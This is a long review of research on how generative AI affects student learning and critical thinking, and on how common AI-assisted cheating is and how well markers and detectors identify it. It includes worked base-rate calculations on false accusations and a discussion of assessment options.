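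Students also took the test within the same 90-minute session, so the trial cannot show whether the harm grows over a school year or shrinks as students notice that copying does not help them. Current systems make far fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did in 2023. This should help students who read the explanations, but those who copy the answers will have even less reason to think.

A well-known trial supports the advocates of AI tutoring. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with an AI tutor and another in an active-learning class, where students work through problems together and instructors help them. The median gain was more than twice as large with the tutor, and students spent less time. The class was well taught, which made it a demanding comparison. But the trial covered only two lessons, and the researchers had designed the tutor for that course,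 using teaching principles. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, accept the result as evidence of what a well-designed tool can do for highly motivated students.

### Brain activity while writing essays

In June 2025, Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released the preprint *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. Fifty-four people wrote essays like those in the SAT admissions test, a third of them with ChatGPT, a third with a search engine and a third with no tools. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) reports that electrodes on their scalps recorded activity across 32 brain regions. Each person used the same method for three sessions. In a fourth session, 18 of them switched. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools, and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT.

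Kosmyna and colleagues reported that the ChatGPT group had the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Some of these effects persisted when the group later wrote without AI. The researchers call this "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, first object to the sample size. They calculate that the study needed about 159 people to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between groups, or about 100 for the more usual 80 per cent chance. It had 54, which gave it about an even chance.

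Kosmyna and colleagues limited themselves to 1,000 analyses of variance, a standard test for differences between groups, on the brain measurements. They did not make clear how they chose these tests or how they corrected for running so many. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 1,000 tests of pure noise would produce about 50 "significant" results. They also used "significant connection" to mean one that was stronger in one group than in another, so the number of these connections does not measure how hard anybody's brain was working.

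Stanković and colleagues also doubt that reciting one sentence from an essay measures learning. People will struggle to quote a sentence they did not write, whether or not they understood the argument. The search-engine group quoted as accurately as the group without tools, although "debt" should have built up there too if it comes from relying on outside help. The study by Kosmyna and colleagues therefore supports the modest conclusion that people remember less of an essay that a chatbot helped to write. They did not test whether the ChatGPT users later reasoned worse about anything else.

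### Randomised trials published in 2026

In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. In each time slot, one computer lab allowed generative AI and had ChatGPT open in a browser tab, while another forbade AI. All the students then took a short test without AI. About a week later, they came back for a longer test and a second essay, both unannounced and without AI.

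Students who could use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on the first test, or about a third of a question out of five, and 0.21 SD higher a week later, or about two-fifths of a question out of ten. The later result is uncertain, because if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7 times in 100. Students with AI also broke the rules on the first test more often, and leaving out those who admitted it reduces the first gap to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so the 0.21 SD gap is more trustworthy.

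The estimates also changed as Contractor and Reyes revised the analysis. In the March 2026 version of the paper, the gain a week later was 0.27 SD. In the July version, essay quality "changes little". In the October version, students who had used AI wrote unaided essays 0.24 SD better than the others. Such shifts are not surprising with about 200 students, but they are a reason to treat the essay result as tentative.

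Of the students who used ChatGPT, 61 per cent only worked alongside it, mostly asking it to explain things, and 9 per cent only had it do the work for them. This 9 per cent scored 1.50 SD higher on their first essays than students without AI, but slightly lower a week later, when they wrote unaided. Critics would predict this pattern, but the students who had ChatGPT do the work numbered only six or seven, and they chose how to use the tool.

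Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers randomly chose some learners and steered them towards using the same AI tool differently. Contractor and Reyes found six of these. In four, learners steered towards explanations or their own effort later scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher than the others. Steering made no clear difference in the other two, including one where written guidance led students to paste questions into the chatbot less but did not raise their exam scores. Telling students to use AI well may therefore not be enough.

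Working adults can also learn less when they use AI. At Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a later quiz without it, compared with 66 per cent for the others, and they were not reliably faster. As in the student trials, people who asked the assistant to explain its code did better than those who delegated the work.

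The largest trial, reported in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), involved 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone between October and December 2025. In half the classes, teachers were to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which asks pupils questions rather than giving answers, for half their maths lessons over eight weeks. The other classes had ordinary lessons. An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

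Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations (SD) more, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Google compares this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of schooling. That sounds large because a typical school year in low- and middle-income countries raises scores by only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD. According to the AEA RCT Registry, where Google registered the trial in advance, the final data included 1,637 pupils, so few dropped out.

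Teachers ran these lessons, setting the objectives, putting pupils in pairs on one device and leading a discussion afterwards. The trial therefore shows that the lessons as a whole worked better than ordinary ones, but not how much of the gain came from Gemini. Google itself writes that the teachers' contribution was as essential as the technology. Stronger pupils also gained more. For a pupil who started one standard deviation below the average, the estimated gain was only about 0.06 SD. This is evidence against the claim, often made by advocates, that AI tutoring will help the pupils who are furthest behind.

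### When students can finish early

The Middlebury students had little reason to hurry, because they had to stay for most of an hour regardless and could win money for correct answers. But a student at home who has a chatbot finish a worksheet in five minutes gets the evening free. The trials described in detail above lasted four months at most, so evidence on effects over years comes from students' records.

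Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used ten years of records from ALEKS, a maths platform for schools and colleges. Most of the team work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to solve by reading and moving a plot on the screen. If the pandemic or weaker preparation had damaged students' maths, they should have done worse on both kinds of problem.

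In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27 per cent for college students, 31 per cent for high-school students and 9 per cent for middle-school students, with no detectable change among fifth graders. In college placement tests, students also spent less time on word problems when unsupervised, but the time did not change when they were supervised.

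Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at questions that the placement tests assigned at random. Under supervision, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 44 per cent. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 25 per cent fall would take a student from 80 per cent correct to about 75 per cent. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports this result as a drop from about 80 to about 60 per cent, which does not match the researchers' estimate because it would cut the odds by more than 60 per cent.

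The records do not show whether a student used AI. But the change is hard to explain any other way, because it affected only problems that are easy to paste into an AI tool and it disappeared under supervision. The comparison will become less useful because AI agents can now read graphs and operate web pages.

Strömberg and colleagues report much larger losses. They combined up to 30 months of homework and exam records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China with a June 2025 survey of when each student had started using AI. About 80 per cent had started by then. The researchers compared how students' scores changed after they started with how scores changed over the same months among students who never started.

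Six months after students began using AI, their homework scores were 18 per cent higher and each assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20 per cent lower. Scores eventually fell by 24 per cent on the high-school entrance exam and by 18 per cent on the college entrance exam. The full loss took about two years to appear. If that is right, short trials miss much of the harm.

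The size of these effects is a reason for caution. A 20 per cent fall in the average exam score was 1.4 standard deviations (SD), which would move an average student down to about the 8th percentile. Strömberg and colleagues point out that averaging seven to nine subjects narrows the spread of scores, and that the effect is about half as large when measured against the spread within a single subject. Even a fall of 0.7 SD is several times the usual gain from an educational programme.

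Students also chose when to start using AI, so something else in their lives may have changed at the same time. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of parents leaving to work elsewhere, which might lead their children both to turn to AI and to do worse at school. Strömberg and colleagues answer that students who don't use AI almost never suffer a 20 per cent drop, so such events cannot explain all of the drop among those who do. That is convincing, but such events may still explain part of it.

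In the study, the loss fell mostly on the 81 per cent of AI users who finished homework unusually fast with high scores, as one would expect if a chatbot had done it. Users who spent as long on homework as other students got similar exam results. This agrees with the American maths records and helps to explain why the Middlebury students gained. Students can learn more per minute with AI and still end up knowing less if it leads them to study less.

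The loss after five months of use shrank from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to about 16 per cent by June 2025, possibly because students or teachers were adapting.

### How meta-analyses reach favourable averages

Despite these results, the best-known meta-analyses give large positive effects. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) examines two of them. Deng and colleagues (2025) combined 62 studies of ChatGPT and found an average effect of 0.70. Wang and Fan (2025) combined 51 and found 0.87. Either figure would make a general chatbot more effective than software built specifically for tutoring.

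Averages like these can come from mixing the two kinds of outcome. Suppose five studies test students with ChatGPT and find an effect of 1.2, and five test them after they lose access to it and find 0.2. The average is 0.7, but students without the tool keep an advantage of only 0.2. Lawson and colleagues compare testing students with ChatGPT to giving them an open-book exam, where higher scores are predictable and show little about learning.

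The comparison groups are as big a problem. To credit ChatGPT with a gain, researchers have to give both groups the same teaching method, study time and practice with the type of test. Many of the studies did not do this, or did not describe the conditions well enough to tell. If one class gets feedback from ChatGPT on three drafts and the other gets none, the first may improve because of the feedback, and a teacher's comments might have worked as well. Lawson and colleagues found that comparisons favouring ChatGPT often had missing information as well as such differences between the groups.

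*Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* lists mistakes in how Wang and Fan extracted data from the original studies. The Nature Portfolio journal that published their paper retracted it, including its 0.87 result, on April 22, 2026. According to GovTech, the editor had found discrepancies that "undermine the confidence the editor can place in the validity" of the analysis.

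Averages from more selective sets of studies are smaller. Contractor and Reyes found a mean effect of 0.19 SD across 14 other experiments, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines ten studies of learning to program and reports a mean of 0.14, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.47 that includes both real harm and a large benefit. The result depended strongly on whether students still had AI during the test.

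### What the large reviews add

Researchers at Stanford reviewed more than 800 studies of AI in schools and found only 20 high-quality studies that could show cause and effect. Stanford SCALE's summary of the rest of the evidence is that students often produce better work with AI, then lose the gain or do worse once they no longer have it. It attributes the same finding to the 2026 *Digital Education Outlook* of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The Turkish trial fits that summary well, but the Middlebury trial fits it only in part, since most of the gain remained a week later.

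The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published a more pessimistic review in January 2026. *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, by Burns, Winthrop and colleagues, concludes that AI's risks to children under 18 currently "overshadow its benefits". The review draws on more than 400 articles and studies, and on interviews with students, parents and educators, focus groups, consultations and expert panels, with participants in 50 countries.

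The method makes that conclusion hard to weigh against the trials. Burns and colleagues conducted a premortem, in which people imagine that a plan has failed and work out why. This is a good way to notice dangers early, but it encourages participants to look for harm. The interviews record what teachers and parents believe, and surveys had already shown that they were mostly worried. Burns and colleagues say they wanted to start a conversation, not to give the definitive word. Their most useful suggestion is that benefits come from "narrow" uses of AI and risks from "wide" ones, which fits the gap between tutoring tools and open-ended chatbots.

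### Which studies measure critical thinking

Most of these studies measured something other than critical thinking:

| Study | Design | Latest measurement | What students had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Experiment | Same session | Solve school maths problems |
| Kestin and colleagues | Experiment | Soon after the lesson | Answer physics questions |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | Experiment | Within four months | Write essays and quote from them |
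| Contractor and Reyes | Experiment | One week later | Answer factual and conceptual questions, write an analytical essay |
| Google | Experiment | After about nine weeks | Solve school maths problems |
| Rismanchian and colleagues | Observational | Up to three years after ChatGPT's release | Solve maths word problems |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Observational | More than two years after first use | Sit school and entrance exams |

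The Middlebury essay comes closest to testing critical thinking. Students had to decide, for instance, which of three obstacles to carbon capture matters most and defend the choice with examples. A week later, those who had used AI had their largest advantage over the others, 0.35 SD, in their use of evidence. That is encouraging for advocates, but a student who remembers more facts about carbon capture will also have more evidence to use. To isolate critical thinking, researchers would have to give students an unfamiliar, flawed argument and see who finds the flaw.

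The exams in China covered more than maths, and the losses were largest in subjects such as politics and geography, averaging 27 per cent. The loss was only 9 per cent in Chinese, the subject closest to essay writing for these students. This smaller loss might count against the idea that AI mainly weakened reasoning, but the scores do not separate argument from memorisation.

Gerlich's study, which the Dutch letter cites, is about critical thinking itself. According to *PAUSE* (2026), it covered 666 people and found a link between AI use and weaker critical thinking. The link was strongest among younger participants, and cognitive offloading accounted for it statistically, but it is only a correlation.

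Asking students whether AI helps them is a poor substitute for testing them. At Middlebury, students who had not been allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual effect. Students who had used it guessed 3 points, which was close to the actual effect. Microsoft (2025), which sells AI tools to schools, also reviews studies in which students overestimated how well they had mastered a skill. A survey in which most students say that ChatGPT helps them think is therefore weak evidence that it does.

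A school system could run a better test in a year. It would randomly assign classes to write their essays with a chatbot that asks questions, with an ordinary chatbot or with neither, and have all of them assess an unfamiliar argument by hand at the end. None of the studies described here did this.

### What each side can claim

Advocates of adoption can point to some well-run trials in which AI raised unaided test scores by about as much as a good school programme. These trials do not show that buying every student a chatbot would do the same. Contractor and Reyes, who tested an ordinary chatbot, say explicitly that their results do not imply that widespread adoption will improve learning overall. Using AI may not prepare students for work either. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that people who rely on these tools as a crutch will not build the skills "to be able to use these tools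 effectively in the future".

Critics can fairly claim that students who get answers from AI often know less afterwards. The Dutch group's statement that AI use "has been shown to hinder learning" is true of that use but too broad as a claim about all AI use. The July 2025 letter's complaint of "insufficient evidence" for learning gains no longer holds for teacher-led maths lessons, where the Sierra Leone trial provides good evidence. The complaint is still fair for critical thinking, but nobody has good evidence of lasting harm to it either.

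The case for restricting AI depends largely on how old students are and where they live. In the American maths records, study time fell most among high-school and college students, whom New York's moratorium does not cover, and did not fall among fifth graders. In the Chinese county, younger secondary students lost more than older ones. The two studies have conflicting findings on age, and neither included children below fifth grade. In both, the damage seems to come from using AI for unsupervised homework, which a ban on school devices does little to prevent. The moratorium does prevent supervised maths lessons with a tutoring tool in grades 7 and 8, the same grades in which pupils in Sierra Leone gained from such lessons. Sierra Leone is short of qualified teachers, so New York would need its own trial to find out whether its pupils would gain as much.

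## What is known about cheating and its detection

In a trial, the researchers know which students had a chatbot. A teacher marking take-home essays usually doesn't, and may disagree with the colleague next door about whether it matters. The faculty whom Watson and Rainie surveyed split over whether a student who follows a detailed AI outline is cheating, and over several other uses:

| Use of generative AI | Legitimate | Cheating | Not sure |
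|---|---|---|---|
| Student brainstorms and refines project ideas | 64% | 22% | 14% |
| Student checks facts, formats citations, adjusts structure | 60% | 23% | 16% |
| Student makes the edits AI recommends for an A | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| Student follows a detailed AI outline | 29% | 52% | 18% |
| Student edits a first draft that AI wrote | 11% | 76% | 13% |
| Teacher edits a first draft of a syllabus that AI wrote | 50% | 30% | 20% |
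| Teacher makes slides with AI | 46% | 32% | 22% |
| Teacher answers students' emails with AI | 26% | 52% | 21% |
| Teacher grades essays with AI | 10% | 71% | 19% |
| Teacher has AI write parts of a journal article | 7% | 82% | 11% |

Opinions vary most on the third row, in which a student writes a paper alone, gives it to a chatbot with the assignment and the grading rubric, asks what would earn an A and makes the changes. A tutor at a campus writing centre might give much the same advice. But a student can accept a chatbot's edits without understanding them, and it is unclear from the scenario whether this one did.

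The scenarios also leave out the teacher's rule, so "not sure" is often a sensible answer. Rules differ from course to course, because 87 per cent of these faculty had written their own policy, while only 35 per cent said their department had one. In the University of Michigan's *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey*, 61 per cent of students reported courses that banned AI completely and 61 per cent reported courses that required them to disclose any use, so at least a fifth must have had courses of both kinds. In a Lumina Foundation and Gallup survey of nearly 4,000 American students, summarised by infoDOCKET (2026), 52 per cent said that at least some of their classes lacked clear guidance.

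Students seem to be surer of the rules than they should be. *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025) reports an August 2024 survey of 1,484 British undergraduates, 85 per cent of whom agreed that they knew what their university allowed. Yet some classified similar behaviour differently. One student with dyslexia had AI turn their own notes into a first draft, then rewrote it, and considered this cheating. Another had ChatGPT write an essay plan and decide how long to spend on each part, and said this was not cheating. Among the 179 students who described what they had done, planning was the most common use, with 44 comments, while only 29 had AI produce the main content.

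Students and faculty agree more about whether a chatbot should write an entire paper. In surveys of American high-school students soon after ChatGPT's release, the "vast majority" said it never should, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education. Many accepted its use for explaining a concept or suggesting ideas.

Faculty are less likely to call the same use of AI cheating when a teacher does it. While 76 per cent consider editing a first draft by AI to be cheating if the draft is a student's paper, only 30 per cent do if it is a syllabus. Teachers' use of AI for grading is closer to students' concerns, since students expect the person who sets an essay to read it.

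Students may be more tolerant of AI grading than their teachers are. Of the 156 students whose answers Gao and colleagues analysed, 37 per cent thought faculty should use AI to grade assignments, while 10 per cent of the faculty in Watson and Rainie's study called it legitimate. The questions and samples differ, so the size of that gap is uncertain. More students, 56 per cent, thought they should use AI in their own assignments, and 26 per cent wanted it for themselves but not for grading. Gao and colleagues write in their summary that 79 per cent of students questioned whether AI output was reliable. That figure is 27 of the 34 students who raised the quality of the output, or about 22 per cent of the 123 who gave a usable answer. A more common worry, at 37 per cent, was that teaching would suffer, for example because faculty would lose touch with what their students understood.

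### How many students cheat with AI

In Watson and Rainie's survey, 78 per cent of faculty said cheating had increased on their campus since generative AI became widely available, 5 per cent saw no change and the rest did not know. Seventy-three per cent had dealt with at least a few cases in their own courses. As with critical thinking, these are only impressions, and teachers cannot easily tell whether cheating has increased or they have become more vigilant.

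Figures on AI use do not measure cheating. In HEPI's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026), 94 per cent of 1,054 British undergraduates said they used generative AI to help with assessed work, but many of them were presumably using it in ways their university allowed.

Asking students whether they cheat produces underestimates because some will not admit it, so Newton used a list experiment. One group of students saw six harmless statements, such as "I wear glasses or contact lenses for reading", and reported only how many were true of them, not which ones. A second group did the same with those six statements plus one saying that they had used AI to cheat on a university assessment in the past year. If the first group averaged 2.50 true statements and the second 2.72, about 22 per cent of the second group must have counted the statement about cheating.

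The list experiment gave an estimate of 21.9 per cent, while 8.9 per cent of the students asked directly said yes. Newton cites a similar study in Vietnam, where the figures were 23.7 and 9.6 per cent. The indirect method is less precise, though. With the standard error that Newton reports, the British figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 9 to 35 per cent. A further 9.4 per cent of the students asked directly had used AI but did not know whether it was cheating. Adding them to those who said yes gives 18 per cent, so some of the gap between the methods may come from confusion about the rules rather than concealment.

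A much larger American study found less cheating. Igor Chirikov, a higher-education researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues surveyed more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities in spring 2024. Science published the results in May 2026, and Chirikov described them in an interview with Kapoor, who writes for the university. At least 9 per cent of students who used AI had cheated with it, compared with Newton's estimate of 26 per cent for the same academic year. Chirikov calls the 9 per cent figure conservative because it counts only students who recognised that their use was against the rules. Newton recruited paid participants online, and most of them had a lot of unsupervised coursework. Either difference could help explain the gap.

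In the American study, 26 per cent of daily AI users had cheated, compared with 7 per cent of monthly users. Frequent use may lead students to cheat, or students inclined to cheat may use AI more. Chirikov says the data cannot show which explanation is correct.

Newer figures are higher. In a spring 2026 Harvard Crimson survey, more than a third of students admitted using AI in ways that broke course rules, according to Harvard Magazine. The survey asked directly, which usually leads to underreporting, but breaking a course policy is easier to admit than "cheating". The rise since 2024 could reflect better tools, more restrictive rules, the wording of the question or which students answered. Sarat (2026), in *47% of Harvard seniors admit to cheating*, reports an even higher figure for cheating in general and points out that the problem is much older than ChatGPT.

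### Why students report more cheating by their peers

For the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) surveyed 1,201 undergraduates at Dartmouth and a national panel of 1,003 American college students, asking them about their peers first and then about themselves. In the national panel, 8 per cent said they copied and pasted AI text into assignments with little editing, but 50 per cent believed their peers did. Whitford (2026), in *Students Say They Don't Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*, lists similar gaps for taking problem-set answers without trying to understand them (11 and 49 per cent) and for drafting essays (23 and 54 per cent).

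Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon offer three explanations for why students report more cheating among their peers than they admit to. Students may hide their own cheating, overestimate how much others cheat, or describe the worst behaviour they have seen instead of what is typical. The third could produce a large gap even if everybody answered honestly. If 8 per cent of students copy and paste, someone who knows the habits of eight classmates has a 49 per cent chance of knowing at least one who does it. But if students reported whatever they had seen any classmate do, nearly all of them should also say that their peers use AI to explain difficult concepts, since 61 per cent of students said they did this themselves. Only 58 per cent said their peers did. The third explanation therefore works only if students answer differently about bad behaviour, perhaps because it annoys them and they remember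 it.

In a survey of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago, 60 per cent said they used AI and 90 per cent thought the average student did, according to The Hechinger Report. The researchers suspect that students are ashamed to admit using it. But the students could all have answered honestly, because if 60 per cent of them use AI, the 90 per cent are right that the average student does.

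The true rate of copying probably lies between the two answers, 8 and 50 per cent, since students have a reason to understate their own misconduct and can't easily judge other students'. That range is too wide to help a dean much.

### Before and after ChatGPT

According to the education magazine Kappan, Lee and colleagues (2024) surveyed students at the same high schools before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and found that cheating rates had not changed. Copying was already widespread. According to LA School Report, a more recent study of nearly 30,000 high-school students by Challenge Success, a nonprofit affiliated with Stanford, found that 32.7 per cent had copied someone's homework in the past month.

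The reported rate of cheating may have stayed constant because students who once copied from a friend now ask a chatbot. It may also have stayed constant because students do not count some uses of a chatbot as cheating and so leave them out of their answers. The comparison covers the technology's first months, when it was much weaker.

Changes in students' writing show some influence from AI. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Mak and Walasek counted eight words associated with ChatGPT, including "delve", "pivotal" and "intricate", in student reports. Use of these words rose sharply between 2023 and 2024 and fell in 2025. The fall does not mean that students had stopped using AI, since newer chatbots may use other words and students may have learned to avoid the well-known ones. The counts also do not show whether a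 teacher had allowed students to use AI.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) examines a programme that has required applicants since 2023 to confirm that they did not use generative AI. A commercial detector identified virtually no AI-written essays in the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, but found that they were common afterwards. If the detector is right, many applicants made a false statement. The rate of AI use may be different in weekly coursework, where less depends on a single piece of work.

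A third comparison uses grades, so it doesn't rely on students' honesty. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, studied more than 500,000 grades in 319 courses at a large public university in Texas between 2018 and 2025. State law requires universities there to publish syllabuses, so Chirikov could use those from just before ChatGPT appeared to calculate what share of each course's tasks involved writing or coding. If AI was doing students' work, grades should have risen most in the courses with the largest share of these tasks.

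Chirikov estimates that the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points, or about 30 per cent, in a course consisting entirely of writing and coding tasks, relative to a course with none. Such tasks made up 24 per cent of the average course, so the estimate implies about 3 more A grades per 100 students in the average course than in one without them. Most of the extra A grades replaced A− or B+ grades.

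In courses where homework counted for 30 per cent of the grade or less, writing and coding tasks made no detectable difference to grades. In courses where it counted for more, the effect was 16 points larger on the same all-or-nothing scale. If students had been learning more, or stronger students had been choosing these courses, grades should have risen in courses that relied on exams too. As a check, Chirikov repeated the analysis with oral presentations, where AI could help much less, and found no effect.

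This is good evidence that unsupervised work has become a weaker guide to what students know. It does not measure how much students cheated, because some of these courses allowed AI. Instructors may also have started giving the benefit of the doubt to work they could not prove was machine-written.

### How well markers and detectors do

In the survey by Watson and Rainie, 66 per cent of teachers thought they were effective at recognising AI-generated work, but only 46 per cent thought their colleagues were. Since every respondent is somebody else's colleague, many must be overrating themselves. Experience does little to correct this, because markers sometimes learn when they have caught an AI-generated text but almost never when they have missed one.

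Tests from 2023 and 2024 did not support that confidence. Newton summarises several studies in which markers did not know which work came from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's essays were at least as good as students' own, and markers had difficulty spotting them. In one study, even markers who suspected AI were not sure enough to start a misconduct investigation. That study used GPT-3.5, which is now long outdated. Markers have had three more years of practice since then, but AI systems have also improved a great deal.

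AI detectors, which estimate whether a machine wrote a text, have a better record. Newton described the tools available by early 2025 as largely accurate but impossible to verify independently, which made the risk of accusing innocent students "unacceptably high". The more recent admissions study used GPTZero's strictest category, "AI written" with high confidence, and got similar results with another detector, Pangram. Virtually no essays from before ChatGPT fell into this category, which implies a very low rate of false alarms on that writing.

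The researchers note that a detector set up to avoid false accusations may classify many AI-written essays as human. They also counted only essays that AI had mostly written, so they left out applicants who used it for half of an essay.

Essays from before 2022 may also be an easier test for detectors than essays written today. At Middlebury College, Contractor and Reyes ran a detector on essays by students who had not been allowed to use AI, and it classified 6.6 per cent of the text as AI-generated. Some students may have broken the rule, and some of the flags may be plain errors. People who read a lot of chatbot prose may also start to write like it, and other researchers have found a similar effect in spoken English. If so, false alarms could become more common even if the detector doesn't change.

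In Watson and Rainie's survey, 31 per cent of faculty used detectors and 23 per cent considered them at least somewhat effective. At least a quarter of the users therefore did not consider them even somewhat effective.

### What a flag proves

Suppose that 1,000 students each submit an essay, that 200 of the essays are AI-written, and that a detector catches 80 per cent of AI-written texts but wrongly flags 2 per cent of human ones. It would flag 160 of the AI-written essays and 16 of the 800 that students wrote themselves, so about 9 per cent of the 176 flagged students would be innocent.

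Now suppose that only 50 essays are AI-written. The detector flags 40 of these and 19 of the 950 human ones, so 19 of 59 flagged students are innocent, or 32 per cent. The software is equally good in both cases. In general,

share of flagged students who are innocent = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*]

where *p* is the proportion of essays that are AI-written, *s* the proportion of those that the detector catches and *f* the proportion of human essays that it wrongly flags. A teacher who reads "98 per cent accurate on human writing" as "98 per cent certain that this student cheated" has confused *f* with the answer to the formula.

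The formula can't be applied properly without knowing *p*, so uncertainty about prevalence matters in individual cases. Newton's 22 per cent is the share of students who cheated at least once in a year, and many of them used AI for less than writing the essay. The share of essays written by AI against the rules is therefore probably below 22 per cent in many courses and above it in a few.

A more cautious detector changes the result considerably. If it wrongly flagged only 1 human essay in 1,000 and still caught 80 per cent of the AI-written ones, about 1 of 41 flagged students would be innocent even when only 50 essays were AI-written. The admissions study suggests that current tools may perform about this well on older prose, but the Middlebury result is a reason to doubt that they do so in every class today.

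The risk of being wrongly flagged also grows over a degree. If a detector flags 2 per cent of honest essays and its errors are independent, a student who honestly writes 20 essays has a 33 per cent chance of being flagged at least once. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a detector that misreads a student's style once will tend to misread it again. Most students would then never be wrongly flagged, while a few would be accused repeatedly, and each accusation would seem to confirm the last.

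Even a correct flag shows only that a machine probably produced the words. It doesn't show that the student broke a rule, and it is harder to check than plagiarism, where a teacher can compare the copy with the original. Chirikov told Kapoor that instructors may spend a long time trying to prove AI use. At Harvard, the council that hears integrity cases wants clear evidence before it takes one up. "If we have to get into guessing, it just doesn't become a case," said Dwight Fee, an assistant dean who has served on it, in a Harvard Crimson report quoted by the UCLA Faculty Association (2026). One professor told Watson and Rainie that their administration would not pursue any AI cases, saying nobody could prove them. Another gives a zero and asks the student to redo the work.

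The obvious next step is to talk to flagged students about their essays. Suppose the teacher in the first example spends 15 minutes with each of the 176 flagged students. If nine out of ten innocent students can explain their essay convincingly, and three out of ten of those who used AI can too, about 114 students remain under suspicion, of whom one or two are innocent. This is much fairer than relying on the flag alone, but it takes 44 hours, and 88 of the 200 AI-written essays now go unpunished.

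### Supervised work and its costs

Many teachers would rather change the assignment than investigate suspected cheating. The surest way to prevent cheating is secure assessment, which students complete under supervision, such as an in-class or oral exam. Chirikov's grade data support this indirectly, because AI had no detectable effect on grades in courses that relied less on homework. The data do not show what happens when a course switches from homework to supervised assessment, because Chirikov classified the courses by their 2022 syllabuses.

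The change would be very large for many universities. Newton's respondents estimated that written coursework made up 52 per cent of their assessment over the previous year, and unsupervised online exams another 28 per cent. Unless students counted some work twice, about four-fifths of their assessment was unsupervised.

Oral exams take a lot of staff time. The courses in the Texas data had 199 students on average, so giving each student a 15-minute exam would take one examiner about 50 hours, not counting marking or rescheduling. Written exams take much less staff time, but Chirikov argues that they test only the narrow set of skills that students can show in a limited time. A philosophy department that moved entirely to handwritten exams could be much more confident about who wrote each answer but learn less about who can sustain an argument.

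A simpler option is to have students do their homework in class. LA School Report describes teachers who have begun to do this. The teacher can then watch each pupil work and help, but has less lesson time for teaching.

Harvard students have reported spending more time on coursework while professors have restricted AI and devices. The Harvard Crimson found the increase, over three years, in an analysis of about 130,000 course evaluations. In a general-education course called "Sleep", weekly work outside class rose from about two hours in spring 2024 to nearly four, and the syllabus now bans technology from lectures and sections. The analysis cannot establish that the ban caused the extra work, since professors could have raised their standards at the same time. Students can also still use chatbots in their rooms when laptops are banned from lectures.

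### Process records and declared use

Teachers can keep long assignments and have more to judge them by if students submit process records, such as notes, early drafts or a document's version history, with the finished essay. Evidence on whether such records deter cheating is scarce. They may be most valuable to honest students whose writing style triggers a detector, because they can show their drafts in response. Someone has to read the records, however, and students must either write in software that logs their work or remember to save it. The records also don't show where the ideas came from, so they cannot settle whether a student followed an AI outline.

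Under a declared-use rule, students may use AI but have to report how. This removes the need for detection if students are honest, and honesty is easier when admitting to AI use carries no penalty. But many students expect one. The Hechinger Report describes a Chicago survey of 98 undergraduates in which respondents thought admitting AI use meant admitting to being "lazy" or unable to do the work independently.

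Students at the University of Oregon gave similar reasons for keeping quiet. *What Your Students Aren't Telling You About AI* (Söken, 2026) describes a project that surveyed 334 undergraduates and interviewed ten. Only one of the ten felt comfortable asking an instructor to clarify an AI policy. One student said that nobody wanted to ask in case the answer was that it was cheating, so people used AI "on the down low". Another does the work unaided if it seems meaningful and uses AI if it is "just busywork", whatever the instructor says. A better assignment might change that student's mind, though a declaration form will not.

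*Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025), a survey of Middlebury students, found that course policies can change how students use AI, but that compliance was uneven. Many students share the concern of Deming, the Harvard dean, about unfairness to honest classmates. In the national panel of the Dartmouth survey, 70 per cent said that AI had made take-home work unfair, and 39 per cent felt they had to use it because their peers did. Among students about to start at Dartmouth, only 14 per cent felt that pressure.

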